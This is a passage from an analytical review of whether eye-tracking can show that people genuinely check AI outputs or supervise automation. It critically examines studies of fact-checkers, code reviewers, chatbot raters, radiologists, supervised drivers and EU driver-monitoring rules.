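The decisions are better evidence of useful checking, since readers with explanations more often verified the wrong advice and then rejected it. But the two outcomes in the table cover only about 55% of cases. In the rest, readers presumably either verified the advice and accepted it anyway or rejected it without verifying it. Depending on the split, readers could have accepted 38% to 83% of the wrong advice without explanations and 31% to 75% with them, so these figures alone can't establish how many errors the explanations prevented. Even with explanations, readers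 accepted nearly a third of the wrong advice without verifying it.

If the AI's answer and the evidence sit side by side with no gap, small measurement errors can make a gaze resting near the border appear to switch between them. A gap wider than the tracker's typical error would prevent most of these false switches. The analyst must also decide in advance whether to count a switch when gaze goes from the answer to the "approve" button and only then to the evidence, because counting rules differ on this.

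A high count can come from aimless looking too. Suppose a reviewer makes n fixations, a share p of them on the AI output and the rest on the evidence, in random order. The expected number of switches is

2p(1 − p)(n − 1)

With 41 fixations divided equally between the two, the formula gives 20 switches. A careful reader would probably make fewer, because reading a passage takes several consecutive fixations on the same side. The count also grows with the number of fixations, so a slow reviewer will tend to score higher than a fast one who checks equally well. The order of the switches is more informative than their number. If a reviewer reads the AI's finding that the heart is enlarged and looks next at the heart, that is better evidence of verification than 20 switches between two large panels.

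### Prompting commanders who had not looked

In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) used gaze to help people during a task instead of grading them afterwards. The 25 participants were students, most with links to the US armed forces. Each had to get a simulated convoy through hostile territory while three computer-simulated operators flew drones that searched for missiles. Participants could stop the convoy, change its route or send a drone elsewhere. The study tested monitoring more than review, because participants had no AI answer to approve or reject.

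An eye tracker in front of the main map display recorded where the participant looked. When something important happened, such as the loss of a drone, the software waited three seconds. If the participant had not looked at the relevant area by then, it displayed a warning message, changed a colour or made a red box blink. Otherwise it did nothing. The software thus treated a look within three seconds as enough to show that the participant knew about the change.

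Each participant did one mission with the prompts and one without, and the researchers varied the order. They scored each mission from 0 to 100, basing half the score on the convoy's remaining health, 35% on the time taken and 15% on reports of air strikes that came too late. Participants scored significantly higher with the prompts (p = 0.013), although Jei and colleagues chart the scores without stating the averages. The improvement was significant among people who did the unprompted mission first (p < 0.001) but not among those who started with the prompts (p = 0.770).

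Practice could produce this pattern. Let T be the gain from the prompts and L the gain from having done one mission already:

- People who start without prompts have both advantages in their prompted mission, so it beats their unprompted one by T + L.
- People who start with prompts have the practice advantage in their unprompted mission, so the difference is T − L.

If the second difference is close to zero, the prompts and practice have about equal effects, and practice accounts for about half of the first group's improvement. The average of the two differences is the effect of the prompts, so practice alone would not explain the overall result. Jei and colleagues also say people may need some experience before the prompts help them. Their data fit either explanation, and they recommend an experiment with separate groups working with and without the prompts.

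The experiment also does not show whether the eye tracker was necessary. The researchers compared prompts that depended on gaze with no prompts, but they did not test showing the same warnings to everyone, which would be cheaper and might have worked as well. Using gaze is supposed to avoid needless warnings, and only a comparison with warnings shown to everyone could measure how much this helps.

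The researchers had to discard two participants' prompted missions because they could not calibrate the tracker. The tracker also covered only one of the four displays, so a commander reading another display would seem to have missed the change and might then miss the prompt too. The researchers are now testing prompts with sound.

88% of participants said they had not noticed the prompts. Jei and colleagues suggest that people can benefit from information they are not conscious of. A simpler explanation is that participants read the prompts but took them for an ordinary part of the display. One participant described seeing the message about a destroyed drone and then looking at the map to decide whether to replace the drone.

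According to the abstract, longer and more frequent fixations on critical areas were associated with worse performance. The evidence comes from comparing the two missions, and mainly concerns the bar that showed the convoy's health. Participants looked at the bar for a median total of 19.0 seconds without prompts and 13.2 seconds with them. The median fixation length was 336 milliseconds without prompts and 301 with them. The number of fixations did not differ significantly.

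Jei and colleagues think commanders looked at the bar more because the convoy was in trouble. The convoy lost health when the enemy attacked it or when the commander kept it waiting too long, so a commander who was doing badly had more reason to check the bar. If so, poor performance caused the looking, and telling commanders to look at the bar less would not help them.

Even this difference is uncertain. The researchers ran 16 tests, comparing four gaze measures in each of four areas. If the prompts had no effect on gaze, chance alone would still produce about one significant result on average. Two results were significant, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.046, but neither would pass the threshold of 0.003 that a standard correction for 16 tests requires.

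Wu and Feit cite earlier research that found the opposite, that people who looked longer and more often at information about hazards were more aware of those hazards. The two findings are compatible because someone who looks at an approaching threat can still act on it, whereas the health bar mostly shows damage already done.

### Why one looking-time threshold does not fit every review

An organisation might still want a simple rule, such as a minimum time each reviewer must spend looking at the evidence. If participants' average looking times in the drone experiment are normally distributed, about 76% of participants would fall short of a 6.5-second minimum on highlighted events and 28% on the others. However, these times come only from events that the participants detected.

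Changing the minimum does not solve the problem when items differ in difficulty and reviewers in skill. Imagine that a proper check takes the following times:

| Reviewer | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 5 s | 20 s |
| New | 15 s | 60 s |

A minimum time short enough to pass the experienced reviewer's proper 5-second check of an easy item would also pass a new reviewer who gives up on a hard item after 20 seconds.

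Reviewers can differ greatly in how they respond to the same display. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) reports on three radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without the findings of an AI detection system. When the system marked an abnormality that was not there, two of the radiologists each accepted the mark in 8.3% of cases, and the third accepted it in 66.7%. When the system missed an abnormality, the third radiologist got 16.7% of cases right with the system's findings and 66.7% without them, while the other two did slightly better with them. The percentages seem to rest on only 12 images of each type, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between accepting one false mark in 12 and accepting eight. A minimum looking time that was adequate for two of these radiologists might do little to improve the third's checking.

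A fairer method would compare each look with what is normal for that reviewer and that item:

expected time = average time × reviewer's usual pace × item's usual demand

Suppose reviewers look at the evidence for 20 seconds on average. If a reviewer usually takes half as long as colleagues, and an item usually takes 20% longer than others, that reviewer should need about 20 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 12 seconds for that item. A look of 11 seconds would then be unremarkable, but a look of 3 seconds would be worth asking the reviewer about. To estimate how long an item usually takes, the organisation needs several people to review it, or at least enough similar items to compare.

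Comparing reviewers with their own usual pace can reveal a change, such as a decline late in the afternoon, but it hides a lasting habit of careless checking. A reviewer who never checks properly will have a fast usual pace, so each careless review will look normal. To find out whether a fast reviewer is skilled or careless, the organisation needs evidence of performance, such as how many seeded errors the reviewer catches.

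Another option is to estimate what a person knows instead of how long they have looked. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, note that people's capacity for attention while monitoring varies with their expertise, their strategies and the load on them at the time. Their software, also for watching four drones, decides when to highlight a reading. For each of the 32 readings it stores the actual value and the value that the person last saw. It then calculates a penalty for everything the person has wrong:

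penalty = sum over all readings of weight × |actual value − value last seen|

A rotor's status has a weight of 100, and the distance to the drone's destination has a weight of 1. If a rotor stops and its value drops from 1 to 0, the penalty is 100 for every time step in which the person has not seen the change. Each highlight adds a penalty of 500 per step, to discourage the software from highlighting everything. A one-step highlight therefore lowers the total penalty if it makes the person see the rotor's change more than five steps sooner.

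The software learned when to highlight by trial and error with a simulated person, whose gaze came from a model of visual attention. It often highlighted critical changes that the simulated person had not seen, and in one example it removed the highlight as soon as the person looked. It sometimes failed to highlight a change when that would probably have helped. Klößner and colleagues have not yet tested it with real people.

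This approach needs no minimum looking time, and it gives more weight to a missed rotor failure than to an outdated distance. However, it assumes that one fixation is enough to learn a reading. That is reasonable for a rotor that is either on or off, but it would not work for a paragraph of text, which takes more than one fixation to read.

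## People reviewing AI-written text and code

Many AI outputs are text or code, and the evidence that could prove them wrong is often more text, which a reviewer cannot check at a glance. Researchers have therefore looked for eye-movement patterns that indicate how hard people are working, how sure they are and whether they will decide correctly.

### Fact-checking with correct and incorrect advice

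Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can’t Always Tell*, used a desk-mounted tracker, the Tobii Pro Fusion, to record the gaze and pupil size of 54 people as they judged whether factual claims were true or false. Each person judged 12 claims, with supporting evidence on the same screen. Four claims came with no AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice. The researchers made the incorrect advice by reversing the recommendation while keeping the length and style similar. After each claim, participants rated their cognitive load and their confidence from 1 to 7.

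| Measure | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated load | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Confidence | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |

People rated their load significantly lower with correct advice than with incorrect advice or none. Both kinds of advice made them more confident, with only a small, non-significant difference between the two. Accuracy did not differ significantly across the three conditions.

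Because each claim had only two possible answers, the last row of the table also shows how often people agreed with the AI. They agreed with 77% of the correct advice and 18% of the incorrect advice, so there is little sign of automation bias. But these participants may have been more alert than ordinary reviewers, because they had the evidence in front of them and the researchers asked them after every piece of advice whether they thought it was correct.

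Sun and colleagues divided the screen into three areas of interest: the claim with its evidence, the AI's advice, and the rating questions. Without advice, people made more and longer fixations on the evidence and the rating questions than with advice, and their pupils were wider when they looked at either area. With correct advice, they made significantly fewer fixations and saccades on the evidence. With incorrect advice, they examined the evidence more than with correct advice, moved their eyes around the advice more, and took longest to reach the rating questions.

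The fact-checkers seem to have relaxed when the advice fitted the evidence and looked again when it did not. The intensive-care doctors did not look back at the evidence in this way, but they had already chosen a dose, whereas the fact-checkers had not yet chosen an answer and still needed the evidence. The pupil result is harder to interpret because the advice panel changed what was on the screen and perhaps its brightness.

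### Predicting the answers of a new person

These differences are averages over many trials, whereas an employer would want to judge one person's review of one item. To test how well eye data could do this, Sun and colleagues trained seven types of machine-learning model to predict whether a person's load and confidence were each high or low, and whether their decision was right. The models used fixations, saccades, pupil size and the time before the first look at each area.

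The researchers used leave-one-subject-out testing, in which they trained a model on 53 people and tested it on the 54th, repeating this for each person. People differ in reading speed, usual fixation length and pupil size, so a model trained on some of a person's trials can learn that person's traits and then perform better on their remaining trials than it would on a new employee's.

Six of the seven models predicted right and wrong decisions from eye data alone with an accuracy of 78% or 79%, which Sun and colleagues call relatively reliable. But participants were right about 79% of the time, so a model that always predicted "right" would do just as well.

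The models' F1 scores suggest that they did something very close to that. F1 combines precision, the share of "right" predictions that are true, with recall, the share of right decisions that the model identifies:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

All six models had an F1 of 0.88, the same as a model that always predicts "right", which has a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 1.

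The area under the curve, or AUC, is a more informative measure. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen right decision higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The table shows the best AUC that any of the seven models achieved from eye data alone. These figures slightly overstate how informative the eye data is, because the best model differs from column to column.

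| Prediction | All trials | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low load | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| High or low confidence | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Right or wrong decision | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

When the advice was incorrect, the right decision was to reject it, so the AUC of 0.61 measures how well eye data separated people who rejected a wrong AI answer from people who accepted one. This is what an auditor most wants to know. Given one person from each group, the best model would rank them correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, participants accepted incorrect advice only about 39 times, so the models had few examples to learn from.

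Load and confidence were somewhat easier to predict, but the gains were still small. The best accuracy for load was 66%. About 62% of trials counted as high load, judging by the scores of one model that seems to have predicted "high" every time, so using the eye data improved on that model by perhaps four percentage points.

Sun and colleagues also gave the models personal background data: demographics such as age, gender and education, experience with AI, knowledge of AI and general willingness to trust technology. Combining these with the eye data raised the best AUC for load from 0.69 to 0.76 across all trials. It raised the AUC for confidence only from 0.67 to 0.68, and for right decisions from 0.62 to 0.65. (These combined figures leave out one type of model, whose published scores contradict one another.)

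The improvement for load is less useful than it looks. Background data alone predicted load at least as accurately as eye data alone in six of the seven types of model. A person's age and education don't change between the 12 trials, so a model that uses only background data makes the same prediction for that person each time. It can identify people who tend to report high load, but it cannot detect a lapse in concentration during a particular trial.

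Using background data in a workplace check would also be unfair, because two reviewers with identical eye records could get different scores if they differed in age or gender. In this study, 48 of the 54 participants were women and two-thirds were under 25, so the models had few examples of other people's behavior to learn from.

Reading comprehension has also been hard to predict for new readers. In *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024) used a person's eye movements over one paragraph to predict how that person would answer one question about it. They tested their models on new readers, new texts and both together. Eye movements sometimes improved on a baseline, but the gains tended to be small. The researchers suggest that the models or the data may be too limited, or that eye movements may carry too little information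 about comprehension at this level of detail.

A more recent model, *LEXIC* (2026), did not do significantly better than an older one when both the reader and the text were new. An employer would face that situation whenever a new reviewer opened a new document.

### When the AI is wrong

Sun and colleagues conclude that the link between eye movements and mental state changes with the AI's advice. Even with background data, the best AUC for predicting confidence was 0.74 without advice, 0.72 with correct advice and 0.65 with incorrect advice. For predicting right decisions, gaze on the advice mattered more when the advice was correct, and gaze on the evidence mattered more when the advice was incorrect.

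This evidence is suggestive at best. Each of these models was trained on only a third of the trials, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be chance. The ranking of measurements also comes from models that barely beat guessing. Sun and colleagues did not run a more direct test, such as training a model on trials with correct advice and testing it on trials with incorrect advice. The differences in average gaze are better evidence that people review correct and incorrect advice differently.

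That would be a serious problem for a workplace check. Suppose an employer trains one on ordinary review sessions in which 98% of the AI's outputs are correct. The check learns that a brief look at the evidence usually goes with a confident, correct decision. If a confident reviewer then looks briefly at the evidence and approves an incorrect output, the gaze record matches the normal pattern and the check passes the reviewer.

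Sun and colleagues recommend giving the model information about the conditions of each trial, including whether the advice is correct. They tested this by using a separate model for each condition. The best AUCs were 0.63 for load, 0.66 for confidence and 0.60 for correct decisions, all slightly lower than those of a single model trained on all the trials. In real work, nobody knows in advance whether the AI's answer is correct, because the reviewer's job is to determine that.

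Seeded errors are an exception, because the employer knows where they are. The reviewer's decision already shows whether they caught a seeded error, but gaze data could help explain a miss, for instance by showing that the reviewer never looked at the relevant paragraph.

### Judging chatbot answers

Companies that develop chatbots often have people compare pairs of answers and use their choices to train the AI. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used a desk-mounted eye tracker to record 24 people doing this kind of work. For each of 30 questions, participants read and rated two chatbot answers and then chose the better one. They could skip questions they felt unqualified to judge.

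On average, participants fixated on about half of the words. This could happen even if they read carefully, because skilled readers skip many short words and a small tracker error can assign a fixation to a neighboring word. Nearly every careful reader would fail a rule that required a fixation on every word.

The researchers hoped to use gaze as an extra source of feedback for training. They found that people spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones, with an effect size of 0.20. If the differences follow a normal distribution, people would spend longer per word on the rejected answer in only about 58% of pairs, so time per word would be a poor guide to any single choice.

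Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took the labels "preferred" and "rejected" from the volunteers who had originally rated the answers, so the labels may not reflect their own participants' choices. Those participants agreed with the labels in 58% of trials, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. In one group of three participants, agreement was only 42%. Disagreeing with the majority is therefore weak evidence that a rater was careless.

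The wording of the answers could explain part of the difference. The researchers also used a model that predicts reading times from the text alone, without data from these participants. It too predicted more time per word for the rejected answers, but the effect was smaller (0.12) and was not significant among the answers that all three people in a group had judged.

Their method of cleaning the data could also hide some skimming. Recorded gaze often drifts up or down, so a fixation can appear on the wrong line. If the word nearest to a fixation was further to the right than the previous fixation and on a different line, the researchers moved the fixation back to the line of the previous fixation. This makes sense for someone reading steadily from left to right, but a person who skims diagonally down the page also jumps to the right and onto lower lines, and the rule would make some of those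 jumps look like ordinary reading. An auditor should therefore keep the uncorrected data as well.

### Programmers checking AI-written code

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured both gaze and success at fixing errors. They asked 28 programmers, mostly students, to check and repair Java code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The researchers had chosen instructions that led Copilot to make 12 representative errors, such as giving a lion feathers.

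The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code and said nothing about its origin to the others. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 did not realise that an AI had written it.

| Measure | Told | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 58% | 45% |
| Total fixation time per task | 254 s | 207 s |
| Average fixation length | 0.49 s | 0.44 s |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 |

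Even the participants who knew about Copilot left 42% of the errors in the code, and the others left 55%. Some participants may have noticed an error but been unable to fix it, since they had only 20 minutes for each task and 12 of them had just finished an introductory Java course.

Participants who knew about Copilot looked longer and fixed more errors, but looking longer may not be why they fixed more. They also tended to use Copilot more while making repairs, and to use the editor's search tools more. The difference in fixation time was borderline significant (p = 0.050), and the difference in average fixation length was not statistically significant (p = 0.090).

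Tang and colleagues also measured the ratio of time people spent looking at the code to time spent on its comments, which contained the instructions given to Copilot. The correlation between this ratio and success was 0.10, so it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in success. It is also unclear how the ratio differed for informed participants, because the researchers report that this group had a higher ratio of code to comments, yet conclude that it paid more attention to the instructions.

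*GazeCopilot* (Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis, 2025) cites the experiment as an example of automation bias. That seems wrong, because most of the participants who did worse did not know that a machine had written the code. Telling people about the AI appears to have made them more careful.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, isolated the effect of labelling code as AI-written. They asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some pieces as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a piece with the label, and others saw the same piece without it.

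Participants looked longer at code labelled as AI-written, especially when it was complex. The label added about 5 seconds (33%) for one six-line piece and 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line piece, but made almost no difference for very short pieces. An organisation that compares reviewers' looking times should therefore give them all the same information about which parts an AI wrote.

Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of detailed reading and long ones as a sign of scanning. The average length of saccades did not change, so they conclude that people reviewed the labelled code for longer but no more thoroughly. But a programmer who reads a function twice with equal care will have the same average saccade length and twice the looking time, and the second reading could reveal an error that the first missed.

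The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them, so the experiment does not show whether the extra time helped. They mention earlier work by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults.

The interviews show that reviewers can look at code in similar ways while checking for different things. One test manager trusted AI to get the logic right but expected poorly written code. This manager spent more time on the labelled pieces, concentrating on their quality, and could have looked straight at a logical error while checking how clearly the line was written. Programmers who trusted AI less concentrated on the logic. Khojah and colleagues found no consistent difference in gaze between participants who had changed what they were looking for and those who had not.

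Gaze revealed more about how people used the instructions given to the AI, which were part of the label. Five participants treated the instructions as a requirement and looked back and forth between them and the code. Seven treated them as documentation, reading them first and then the code, and two did both. This back-and-forth is reasonable evidence that someone compared the code with the instructions, but that comparison will not reveal errors or omissions in the instructions themselves.

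Many studies of code review also depend on knowing which line a person looked at. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), 37 people reviewed code changes with help from Copilot or a peer. The paper describes its tracker, a Tobii Pro Fusion, as precise enough to locate gaze on a single line of 10-point text. But in the test by Alecka and colleagues, that model's average error would span nearly three such lines. Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by using 20-point text and recalibrating before each task.

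Software can track which code was on the screen. *GAZEAIDE* (2026) links gaze to places in the code and lets a researcher replay the record. An auditor could use such a tool to find a function that never appeared on the reviewer's screen, which is stronger evidence of a poor review than a short look at it would be.

Other tools assess the programmer's mental state or work. *GazePrinter* (2026) describes iReview, a prototype by Hijazi and colleagues that predicts the quality of a code review from gaze and small variations in heart rate. Elfares and colleagues built software that infers when a programmer is struggling and prompts Copilot to improve the code. In a test with 25 developers, participants understood the resulting code better than code from ordinary Copilot or from a fixed prompt written as if they were struggling with everything.

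Their software shows why a threshold that works for assistance may be unsuitable for judging people. It treats a programmer as struggling if, for example, the average fixation lasts more than 241 milliseconds or the pupils widen by more than 0.1 mm. Elfares and colleagues took these limits, and two others for the rate of fixations and the length of saccades, from the averages of a different group of novices reading well-structured code. Roughly half of any similar group would be on the wrong side of each average. If the four measures were independent, the share of people with at least one sign of difficulty would be

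1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%

The measures are related, so the true share is probably lower, but many people reading clear code would still seem to be struggling. A coding assistant that made this mistake would rewrite the code unnecessarily. An employer who used the same limits to assess reviewers would be comparing them with other people who were doing a different task.

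## Radiologists, drivers and readers who looked without noticing

All the gaze measures described so far, from fixation counts to switches between an answer and its evidence, rest on the assumption that people take in what they look at. They usually do, but a person concentrating on one thing can miss another in plain view, an effect called inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris asked people to count the passes in a basketball video, and many didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

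### A gorilla in the lung scans

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) ran the same kind of test on experts doing something close to their normal work. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT images for lung nodules, small lumps that can be an early sign of cancer. Each set was a stack of thin slices through the chest that the radiologist scrolled through. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to a few slices of the last set. An eye tracker recorded where each radiologist looked.

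*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) reports that only four of the 24 radiologists noticed the gorilla, and that none of the untrained people who did the same search noticed it. Twelve of the 20 radiologists who missed it had looked straight at it.

If the four who noticed the gorilla also looked straight at it, then 12 of the 16 radiologists who looked at it (75%) did not notice it. With so few people, the true share could be from about half to over 90%. Even at the low end of that range, a direct look was poor evidence that a radiologist had seen the gorilla.

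*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) found five papers on the effect in radiology, and some of them used unexpected findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass. Radiologists are typically expected to report such findings even when they are searching for something else, according to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (2019). The objection that radiologists have no reason to look for gorillas, and that missing one harms nobody, therefore doesn't apply to those studies.

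People who review AI outputs also tend to look for a particular error. Someone checking whether a drafted prescription has the right dose might look straight at the wrong patient's name without noticing it. Seeded errors could make this worse if they are all of one kind, because reviewers would learn to search for that kind.

Expertise does not reliably prevent inattentional blindness. Skilled basketball players were more likely than novices to notice the gorilla in the original video, but *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that expertise can also make people more prone to such blindness.

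### Drivers who kept their eyes on the road

Victor and colleagues (2018) studied drivers supervising an automated system that almost always worked. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same drivers' reactions in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

The 76 participants each spent 30 minutes on a test track in a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, following another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat acted as the automation. The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and intervene when necessary, for example if an object was in the lane. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder to watch the road.

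At the end of the drive, a garbage bag or an inflatable car lay in the lane. It came into view about 11 seconds ahead, but the car in front then hid it until swerving away about 3 seconds before the Volvo would hit it. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the object. All but one driver kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the drivers who crashed, none braked, about half never steered, and a third never put a hand on the wheel.

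The researchers judged gaze from video and counted any look forward through the windscreen as a look at the road. The result therefore does not prove that every driver fixated on the object, although Pipkorn and colleagues think most drivers kept looking at it once they had noticed it.

The researchers attribute the crashes to what the drivers expected. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that, despite the instructions, they had expected the car to act. The table compares drivers who reported high and low trust in the car's ability to handle the object. The four drivers who reported intermediate trust did not crash.

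| Measure | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 46 | 26 |
| Crashes | 21 | 0 |
| First sign of surprise (median time before reaching the object) | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Start of steering (median time before reaching the object) | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

Drivers with high trust showed surprise about as early as the others but steered 0.8 seconds later, or about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Many of them had apparently noticed something and waited for the car to deal with it, which is a different failure from missing the gorilla. A reviewer might fail in the same way by noticing an odd figure in an AI's report and assuming the AI had a reason for it.

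Pipkorn and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on predictive processing, a theory that the brain predicts sensory input and responds when the prediction fails. The image of an obstacle expands as a driver approaches it. A driver who is steering and braking expects to keep that expansion small and acts when it grows, while one who expects the car to brake tolerates more of it before acting.

Simple geometry shows why waiting is dangerous. At a constant speed, the image expands at roughly

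rate = w / (v × t²)

where w is the obstacle's width, v is the speed and t is the time left before impact. For a car 1.8 metres wide and a speed of 70 km/h, the rate is 0.6 degrees a second with three seconds left, 1.3 with two seconds left and 5.3 with one second left. A driver who waits for unmistakable expansion has very little time to steer.

Expectation cannot fully explain the crashes, because 25 of the drivers with high trust avoided the object. Participants also rated their trust after the event, so some who had just crashed may have exaggerated how much they relied on the car. The test took place on an empty track, where people probably felt safer than in traffic.

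Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers with that requirement crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 without it (26%).

Gaze earlier in the drive was more informative than gaze just before the crash. Tivesten and colleagues examined the preceding 30 minutes and found three patterns associated with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, keeping gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to reminders. The first pattern appeared in 70% of the drivers who crashed. Drivers with the second pattern would have scored very well under any rule that rewards looking at the right place, despite their higher risk.

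A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), also found that people supervising automation responded to hazards later than people driving manually. It found only one significant difference in how soon participants first looked at a hazard, which the researchers warn could be due to chance.

### Reading while thinking about something else

*Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that people's minds wander for 20–40% of their reading time. Mind wandering reduces their comprehension.

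To study mind wandering during reading, researchers usually interrupt people as they read and ask whether they were thinking about the text. They then compare the eye movements just before "yes" and "no" answers. Reichle and colleagues did this with four people who read the whole of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. The readers looked at words for longer when their minds were wandering, but later experiments found the opposite or no difference.

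In the cascade model, inattention first weakens the processing of individual words, then the understanding of sentences and of the whole text. Attentive readers spend less time on common, predictable words and often skip them. This effect seems to disappear during mind wandering, according to *Spontaneous Cognition and Epistemic Agency in the Cognitive Niche* (2018). A reader would then spend about as long on "the" as on "thrombosis".

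Software could look for that pattern if it were dependable. Mézière and colleagues combined 16 datasets to see which eye movements change during mind wandering. Only two of the 11 measures differed reliably. People skipped more words and made fewer fixations on each word.

The increase in skipping was small. Mézière and colleagues measured it with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

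Their average difference was 0.24. At that difference, someone who skips 30% of words when attentive would skip about 41% when their mind wanders. An easier document could have a similar effect.

The difference in fixations per word looks much larger, with an effect size of 0.90, but it comes from only four datasets. Two of these are from Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with children, where expert raters judged whether a child's mind was wandering by examining the child's eye movements. A difference in eye movements was therefore to be expected in those two datasets.

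Both measures also require a tracker accurate enough to identify individual words, which eye-tracking glasses usually are not.

Blinking did not differ on average across seven datasets (effect size 0.01), which is a further reason to doubt that blink rate measures a reviewer's attention, at least during reading. Some of the other measures, such as average fixation length, may differ by an amount the researchers had too little data to detect.

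Machine-learning models can combine many weak signs of mind wandering. Bixler and D'Mello's models detected it with 59% to 74% accuracy. Measures taken over a whole stretch of reading were more useful to such models than measures for individual words, so less accurate eye trackers may be good enough.

But suppose a model is right 72% of the time, whether the reader is attentive or mind wandering. It would flag 37% of passages for someone whose mind wandered 20% of the time, and 46% for someone whose mind wandered 40% of the time. Doubling the mind wandering would raise the share of flagged passages by only nine percentage points, which ordinary differences in reading habits could easily hide.

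Schad and colleagues used a method closer to what an employer needs. They gave 30 high-school students stories containing deliberate errors, from mistakes in grammar and meaning to gibberish, and treated a missed error as a sign of mindless reading. A reader may notice a misspelled word and still miss a sentence that contradicts the previous page, so an employer who seeds errors in documents should include some that a reader can catch only by following the argument.

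### Noticing without looking

Gaze records can also make people seem less attentive than they are. A driver can notice a brake light at the edge of vision, and a reviewer can notice a red warning beside the text without looking at it.

Li, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Covert attention dynamically shapes decision making*, measured this kind of attention while people moved their eyes freely and chose between options on a screen. Many models of choice estimate it only indirectly. In one popular model, while a person looks at option A, evidence in favour of A over B builds up at a rate proportional to

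value of A − θ × value of B

The number θ represents how much an option counts while the person is looking at the other one. If θ is 0, the person ignores B while looking at A, and if it is 1, gaze makes no difference. The model uses the same θ for every option and every moment.

Li, Hunt and colleagues found that people gave more covert attention to options that were valuable or relevant to the choice, and as a result gave less attention to the place they were looking at. Covert attention also weakened the usual link between looking at an option and choosing it.

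A gaze record can therefore be wrong about attention in two ways at once. If a reviewer's eyes rest on a paragraph while they attend to an alert beside it, the record shows a look at the paragraph they barely took in and no look at the alert they noticed.

Gaze is still relevant to decisions. In *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, Shevlin, Krajbich and colleagues (2026) simultaneously recorded people's eye movements and brain activity as they learned about and chose between food lotteries. Activity in two frontal brain areas followed the accumulated evidence, weighted by where the person had looked.

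With covert attention, people can notice a colour, a movement or a large symbol well away from their point of gaze, but they cannot read ordinary text there. A reviewer looking elsewhere might notice that a source document is open without being able to read it.

### Cameras that monitor drivers

Millions of people will soon have their gaze checked whenever they drive. Since July 2026, every newly registered car in the European Union has had to monitor its driver with a camera, according to n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026). A United Nations regulation based on the EU's passed in March 2026 by 35 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2025).

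The technical rules in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) divide the driver's surroundings into areas of interest. The important one is roughly everything more than 30 degrees below eye level, such as the lap and the gear lever. It normally excludes the windscreen, the windows and a 10-degree margin around them. The car must warn a driver who looks into this area for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Manufacturers may allow another 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions.

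A car travels 49 metres in 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h and 126 metres at 130 km/h, so even a driver who never triggers a warning can travel a long way without watching the road. The rules could also allow drivers to look down repeatedly, because each manufacturer decides how long a glance away from the lower area must last before the timer restarts. If half a second is enough, a driver could look down for 3.4 seconds out of every 3.9, or 87% of the time, without a warning.

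The rules do not require the car to detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Manufacturers may add warnings for this "cognitive distraction". A driver may avoid a warning by holding a phone up in front of the windscreen, because the camera measures gaze direction, and looking that way counts as acceptable.

People learn to work around attention checks. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Gershon, Haus and colleagues (2025) followed 14 drivers who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. They found that the drivers learned the sequence of its attention reminders and used the gaps between them for other activities.

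The evidence that monitoring improves drivers' responses is mixed. Everyone in the test-track study was subject to attention reminders, so it cannot show whether more drivers would have crashed without them. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands on the wheel. These drivers intervened more successfully when the car silently drifted out of its lane. This supports giving reminders consequences, but it does not show that a reminder alone would have helped.

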